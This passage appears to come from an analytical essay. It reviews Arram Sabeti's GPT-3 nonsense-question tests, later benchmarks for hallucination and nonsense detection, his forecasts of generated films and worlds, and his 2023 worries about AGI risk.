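Next, Sabeti took four of the nonsense examples in his own prompt and turned them into sensible questions with similar wording. He tried eight versions, and GPT-3 called six of them nonsense. It rejected all three questions about rainbows in Hawaii, "Where do people learn to play piano?", "Where do I learn to play piano?" and, narrowly, "How do you spackle a wall?" It answered the question about the square root of 16 and "How do I learn to play piano?"

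The count of 29 out of 36 excludes all eight rewrites. Sabeti's conclusion mentions the problem in one sentence but gives no number. Adding the eight rewrites and the five checks on chickens, cows and geometry gives 36 out of 49, which lowers the recognition rate from 81 to 73 percent. Sabeti kept rewording a question after a failure and stopped after a success, which could exaggerate the failure rate. But GPT-3 also failed three of the four first attempts, the same proportion as in all eight.

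Sabeti called this overfitting, which usually means that a model in training learns incidental details of its examples along with the intended rule. GPT-3's parameters did not change here, but the examples in the prompt had a similar effect. They fit the rules "reject questions that have no possible answer" and "reject questions about rainbows and Hawaii" equally well, and GPT-3's replies evidently depended partly on the second kind of rule.

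The piano questions suggest a bias that Sabeti missed. Both "Where" examples in his prompt are nonsense, as both "How" examples were before he added the tire and radio examples. GPT-3 rejected both piano questions beginning with "Where" and answered the one beginning with "How". Sabeti chose the "How" wording because he thought it was more common, which may also have helped. Adding two sensible "Where" examples would have distinguished between the explanations, but he didn't try that.

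Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, suspected a broader version of the same problem, that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. The pseudonymous rictic had already revived "yo be real" in *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 nonsense*, a 2022 reply to Douglas Hofstadter's claim that GPT-3 was clueless. Davis (2022) added a third permitted reply, "I don't know", and published every question he ran with that prompt. He asked whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system, which is odd but easy to answer, and GPT-3 answered "Yo be real". He asked if anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet, and it answered "I don't know". Davis concluded that it did better than chance but was "certainly not reliable".

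This was close to an experiment that Sabeti had proposed. He had noticed that GPT-3 rejected half of his unknowable questions, such as what Cleopatra ate on the day she met Julius Caesar, and wondered whether a prompt could teach it to tell unknowable questions from nonsense. The comments under rictic's post show how hard that was to settle. One commenter listed answerable questions that GPT-3 had called nonsense. Another reran them, keeping the likeliest of 20 candidates GPT-3 generated for each reply, got much better answers, and blamed the earlier ones on "bad sampling". That may well be right, but the same explanation could be used to defend a claim of ability after any failure.

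Another objection in the same thread applies to Sabeti's test even where GPT-3 succeeded. Nonsense questions are rare in ordinary text, and a prompt that announces them makes them much easier to spot. The commenter guessed that the announcement raises the starting probability of nonsense from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 3. To become 80 percent sure that a question is nonsense, a reader starting from 1 in 3 needs evidence that is 8 times as likely for a nonsense question as for a sensible one. A reader starting from 1 in 10,000 needs evidence that is about 40,000 times as likely. After the repair, 5 of the 15 examples in Sabeti's prompt were nonsense questions, the same 1 in 3 that the commenter guessed.

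Because nonsense questions are rare, such a prompt could wrongly reject many more questions than it rightly rejects. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 questions are nonsense and GPT-3 performs as it did in Sabeti's tally. It would catch about 9 of the 10 and wrongly reject about 190 of the other 990. If none of those 990 were unknowable, it would still reject about 76 of them.

### Guessing and consistency in 2026

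Sabeti counted a made-up answer to an unknowable question as a success, because GPT-3 had treated the question as sensible. He marked GPT-3 right for predicting that the New York Yankees would win the World Series in 2055, and wrong for refusing to guess what Cleopatra ate for breakfast. Tests of factual reliability now usually count made-up answers as errors and refusals to guess as correct.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026), for example, takes two scores from its factual test, AA-Omniscience. Accuracy counts for 10 percent of the firm's overall index, and "non-hallucination", or not making answers up, counts for 5 percent. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). That ranking doesn't show how often Astra made up answers, which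 the second score measures. A non-hallucination score would have penalized GPT-3 for answering half of Sabeti's ten unknowable questions.

BullshitBench is a direct successor to the nonsense questions. Arena, a site that compares models, describes it as 100 nonsense questions in software, finance, law, medicine and physics. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every vendor accepted the nonsense at least half the time until late 2025, when Anthropic's Claude models began to object to more than 70 percent of it. But a model that objected to everything would get full marks on a test containing only nonsense. Sabeti's test guards against that by including sensible questions, and *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) does so by pairing flawed problems with solvable versions. Repeating a test also matters,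 because scores can vary between runs. In three runs of the 2026 test, Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the same 30 flawed problems.

Sabeti's eight rewrites are closest to the tests in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). *Humanity's First Exam* has 544 questions that are easy for people, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, and in every family they succeeded at least once in four attempts. Their average fell to 85.8 percent when a family counted only if a model succeeded consistently across variants and repeated runs. Much of that drop comes from requiring several successes, since four independent attempts that each succeed 97 percent of the time will all succeed only 89 percent of the time. Most of the remaining errors involved reading images, which GPT-3 could not do.

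Sabeti's rewrites form four small families of the same kind: the wall, the rainbows, the square root and the piano. GPT-3 answered at least one wording in two families. The square root was the only family in which it answered every wording, and Sabeti had tried only one wording there.

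## Forecasts about generated worlds and AGI

GPT-3's successes led Sabeti to expect far more from later models. In his first post, *GPT-3*, on 9 July 2020, he called the model "hilarious and frightening" and said he felt "full AGI might not be too far away". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. This was a first impression, and he gave no date or argument for it. The MIT Technology Review article *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless* quoted his tweet about seeing the future, but its subtitle says that the model "won't bring us closer to true intelligence".

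Sabeti set out his expectations at length in *The Generative Age*, dated 15 September 2020. The essay is about the future of entertainment, and he discusses AGI only in the endnotes. Readers of his drafts included Nick Cammarata, whose nonsense prompt Sabeti had tested in July; Ben Mann and Amanda Askell, who co-authored OpenAI's paper on GPT-3; and Emmett Shear, a co-founder of Justin.tv.

### From cheap films to Generative Reality

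Sabeti begins by suggesting that a film that costs Hollywood $300 million might one day cost a few cents to generate. He calls this a drop by a factor of a billion, though a drop that size would leave a cost of 30 cents. He thought such a drop would create a different medium, because people could have endless new material for any film or show they liked. He wrote that AI would do for production "what the internet did for distribution".

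Sabeti also expected viewers to be able to change what they watched without technical skill. He imagined sliders that make a film grittier or funnier, *Star Wars* as Christopher Nolan would direct it, and a Harry Potter film starring Taylor Swift. He expected fans to be keen users, and pointed out that fanfiction.net already had 800,000 Harry Potter stories. He had enjoyed making a character in a GPT-3 scene suddenly act out of character to see how the others would make sense of it, and wanted to do the same with video.

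Sabeti thought virtual people who pass for real ones, at least in short conversations, would probably arrive first. Some people were already getting emotional support from chatbots. He expected chatbots to become much more appealing once talking to one was like a video call with a friend, or with Abraham Lincoln or Professor Dumbledore. He also expected licensing characters and celebrities to become a big business.

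He was less careful about video games. In an endnote he suggests that pre-written dialogue for minor characters is one of the biggest things holding games back as an art form, and that GPT-3 makes it unnecessary. But his own science fiction story had lost track of its characters and changed genre once it outgrew the context limit. A game character with the same limit would forget the player after 1,500 words, so it would not be obviously better than a scripted one.

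Sabeti expected that before AI could make a whole film alone, people would guide increasingly powerful tools by picking and combining the best outputs, as he did with GPT-3. As the tools improved, people would need less technical skill, until good taste was enough to make great art. Eventually, AI would produce work that people could not improve.

The price of a few cents applies to that last stage. If a two-hour film consists of 900 eight-second clips, and one generated clip in three is good enough, somebody has to watch 2,700 clips, which is six hours of footage. That much of a person's time costs more than a few cents, however cheap the computing becomes.

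The final step is *Generative Reality*, Sabeti's name for a single medium that merges films and games. A neural network would generate high-definition video and sound in real time, rather than playing a finished film or drawing scenes from models and rules made by developers, as a game engine such as Unity does. Viewers could change anything in the story or enter it themselves. Sabeti thought people would still want passive entertainment, and that the same software would provide both passive and interactive forms. He acknowledged that fully immersive virtual reality still lacked important technologies, such as haptics, which reproduce touch.

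### The forecasts against later evidence

Sabeti gives timelines for two different things. He says films costing a few cents might arrive "within our lifetimes". If that means fifty years, costs would have to fall by about a third every year, which is fast but not absurd. Nobody will be able to call that forecast wrong for decades. He also reports that a researcher, whom he doesn't name, told him "fully generative movies" could arrive in under five years. Sabeti thought this seemed very fast, though he was sure all of it was closer than most people realized.

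The researcher's five years ended in September 2025. The Institute of Network Cultures' *Slop Cinema* (2025) reports that *Total Pixel Space*, a nine-minute video by the filmmaker and composer Jacob Adler, won the grand prize at Runway's AI film festival that May. If "fully generative" means that AI makes the pictures, the researcher was right about short films, though nine minutes is about a tenth of a feature. Adler's film is not an example if the term means that a person asks for a film and AI does the rest, because he is an experienced filmmaker. Runway also sells AI video tools, and a festival winner is hand-picked, as Sabeti's own samples were. The film shows what skilled people can make with the tools, not what the tools usually produce. On this evidence, Sabeti was right to doubt the five-year guess, and his intermediate stage of tools guided by people describes Adler's film fairly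 well.

Generated worlds that a person can enter arrived at about the same time. In August 2025, Google DeepMind announced Genie 3, a "world model" that turns a text description into a scene and generates what the user sees as they move through it. It ran at 24 frames per second and kept a scene consistent for a few minutes. Users could type in changes, such as different weather. Genie 3 was recognisably the technical core of Generative Reality, less than five years after the essay, but it lacked the rest of what Sabeti described, above all a story and people worth talking to.

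Sabeti's forecast about virtual people is harder to check. He gave no date for it, and his test was whether people could tell them from real ones in a short conversation. The popularity of chatbots wouldn't show whether they pass that test, since some people were already getting emotional support in 2020 from chatbots much cruder than the virtual people he expected.

### A reality made of solid chocolate

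Sabeti found all this exciting, but he also worried that generated worlds could draw people away from the real one. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Most animals, including humans, are susceptible to a *superstimulus*, an exaggerated version of something they naturally respond to.
2. By watching how people react, AI could learn what they want better than they understand it themselves.
3. Generative Reality could therefore consist entirely of superstimuli, fitted to each person.
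4. People might find such worlds so compelling that they stop engaging with the real one.

Sabeti writes without qualification, "This will be addictive". But he hesitates to predict the end of civilisation because such predictions are "famously usually wrong", and says only that the possibility is worrying to imagine.

Good evidence from animals supports the first premise. The zoologist Niko Tinbergen found that some nesting birds would rather sit on an oversized model egg than on their own. Sabeti's human examples are much weaker. He writes that Google once used AI to develop the best chocolate chip cookie, and that it settled on solid chocolate. He gives no source, and Google's researchers reported a different result in *Bayesian Optimization for a Better Dessert* (2017). Their software proposed recipes, people tasted the results, and the winning recipes still made cookies. Surprisingly,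 the California winner had much less sugar and the Pittsburgh winner had some cayenne pepper. In that experiment, the cookies people liked best did not come from adding more and more of one ingredient.

He also writes that thousands of people were depressed after the film *Avatar* because their own lives weren't as appealing. In 2010, CNN described a fan forum where a thread about coping with such feelings had more than 1,000 posts, some from fans offering help. The thread is evidence that some viewers felt low after the film, but not that thousands did, and it doesn't show how long the feeling lasted.

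The second premise depends on what "want" means. Software that tracks viewing can learn what keeps people watching, which is often not what they would choose on reflection. Someone who stays up until three with a series may regret it the next morning. Sabeti's worry follows fairly easily if AI learns only what holds attention. But AI that learned what people want better than they know it themselves should also learn that they want to sleep, keep their friends and do something real, and if it acted on that, it might sometimes tell them to stop. The worry therefore depends on AI that understands people's impulses very well but either doesn't understand their considered wishes or ignores them. A company that earns money from viewing time would have a reason to build such a system, but Sabeti doesn't discuss who would own these worlds or how they would make money.

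He mentions that philosophers have long built thought experiments around simulated realities. The best known is Robert Nozick's experience machine, from 1974, which gives a person any life they like as a perfect illusion. Nozick thought people would have good reason to refuse it, because they want to do things, not just feel as if they had done them. If he was right, people have at least one desire that no generated world can satisfy. But someone who refused a lifetime in the machine might still accept another hour in it every evening.

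The last step, from a compelling world to one that people no longer leave, is the weakest. Most people who enjoy films, games and social media still have jobs and friends, which suggests that entertainment can be very absorbing without taking over people's lives. But none of these adapts to each person as fully as the worlds Sabeti imagined, so they don't rule out his scenario.

In October 2022, Willison (2022) quoted a similar worry from Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Clark expected people to generate their own custom realities in text, video and music, and was concerned that "everyone loses a further grip on any sense of a shared reality". This would require much less change than Sabeti's scenario. If everyone spent two hours each evening watching a film that nobody else would ever see, they could keep their jobs and friends and still have little culture in common.

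A later essay from the Prindle Institute, prompted by OpenAI's video generator Sora, uses the philosopher Jean Baudrillard's idea of *hyperreality*, in which images lose their connection to anything real. It argues that a comfortable stream of images draws people away from activities that are "integral to human flourishing". Pleasant images that are always available are enough to do this, even if they aren't superstimuli. Neither this essay nor Sabeti's supports its argument with measurements.

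### AGI and human survival in the endnotes

In an endnote to *The Generative Age*, Sabeti says that Generative Reality would be trivially possible with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, but that it looks possible, and fairly close, even without it. He adds in brackets that he suspects AGI "isn't much further off than Generative Reality".

This puts the two in order but gives no date for either, because he never dates Generative Reality. He also offers it only as a suspicion, introduced with "for what it's worth", and doesn't argue for it.

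In the other endnote, Sabeti writes that the essay, like all guesses about the future, follows a few trends and ignores the rest. It also assumes that "humans will continue to exist" and stay relatively unchanged. These assumptions are conditions for the forecast to apply, not a prediction or warning about human survival.

Together, however, the notes limit the forecast more than he points out. If AGI comes soon after Generative Reality, people may have only a short time to enjoy generated worlds, or lose themselves in them, before AGI changes their lives much more. The essay doesn't cover how to make AGI safe or whether governments should regulate it.

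### "I'm scared of AGI"

*The Generative Age* was still the newest post on Sabeti's blog in a copy stored in April 2026. He wrote about AI again in a Twitter thread on 2 April 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, and this appears to be his latest substantial public statement on the subject. A copy of the thread survives on the aggregator site Upcarta.

Sabeti is far more alarmed in the thread than in the essay. Sabeti (2023) begins with "I'm scared of AGI" and says he finds it confusing that people can be so dismissive of the risks. It seems clear to him that superintelligence will arrive "in our lifetimes", and he sees no reason to be confident that it will go well. He jokes that GPT-4 looks "two paperclips and a ball of yarn away from being AGI". He also quotes other people on the chance that AI will end human survival, which he had assumed in a 2020 endnote.

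He argues mainly by analogy, asking readers to imagine a new nuclear reactor that will make free power, although half of nuclear engineers see at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad catastrophe and safety engineers put it above 30 percent. For comparison, he notes that Russian roulette carries a 17 percent chance of death. The reactor figures come from two surveys about AI. In one, 48 percent of 738 machine-learning researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. In the other, 44 people working on AI safety gave an average of about 30 percent for something terrible happening.

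The surveys show that the worry was common among experts, but the analogy makes their estimates look firmer than they were. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk from tests of its parts and the record of earlier reactors, while the AI researchers were guessing about machines that nobody had built. AI Impacts, which ran the larger survey, contacted about 4,300 researchers, but only about 17 percent took part, and their median estimate for an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent. The smaller group had chosen to work on AI safety, many presumably because they already thought the danger was serious. Still, even 5 percent would be far too high for a power station, so Sabeti's comparison doesn't depend on the larger figures.

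He also gives a reason to expect trouble. He argues that laws never describe human values completely, and that they work only because the people who interpret them share nearly all their genes and the same basic emotions. An AI much smarter than people would not share these, he says, and nobody knows how to give it human values "even in theory". He doesn't address the possible reply that a model trained on human writing learns a great deal about how people interpret rules, or the counterargument that an AI could know what people mean and still not act on it.

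Sabeti recalls telling people 10 or 15 years earlier that he was worried about AI, and getting the impression that they thought he was a nut. That would have been between about 2008 and 2013. In his early IdeaMensch interview he expressed only optimism about general AI, though he may also have been worried at the time.

Little is recorded about his investments, but in the thread he also says he has invested in two AGI companies, which he doesn't name. He says he is friends with dozens of researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Brain, and that almost all of them are worried. His trust in the large AI labs had fallen because they seemed to be starting the arms race they had warned against. Anticipating a charge of hypocrisy, he added that the labs he had invested in were "explicitly focused on safety". This answers that charge better than it answers his own complaint, because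 the labs he now trusted less had also warned of the danger.

Sabeti said that government intervention "could be warranted", although he was "generally the last person" to call for it. He proposed no particular law, but referred readers to a blog post by Holden Karnofsky on how governments could help.
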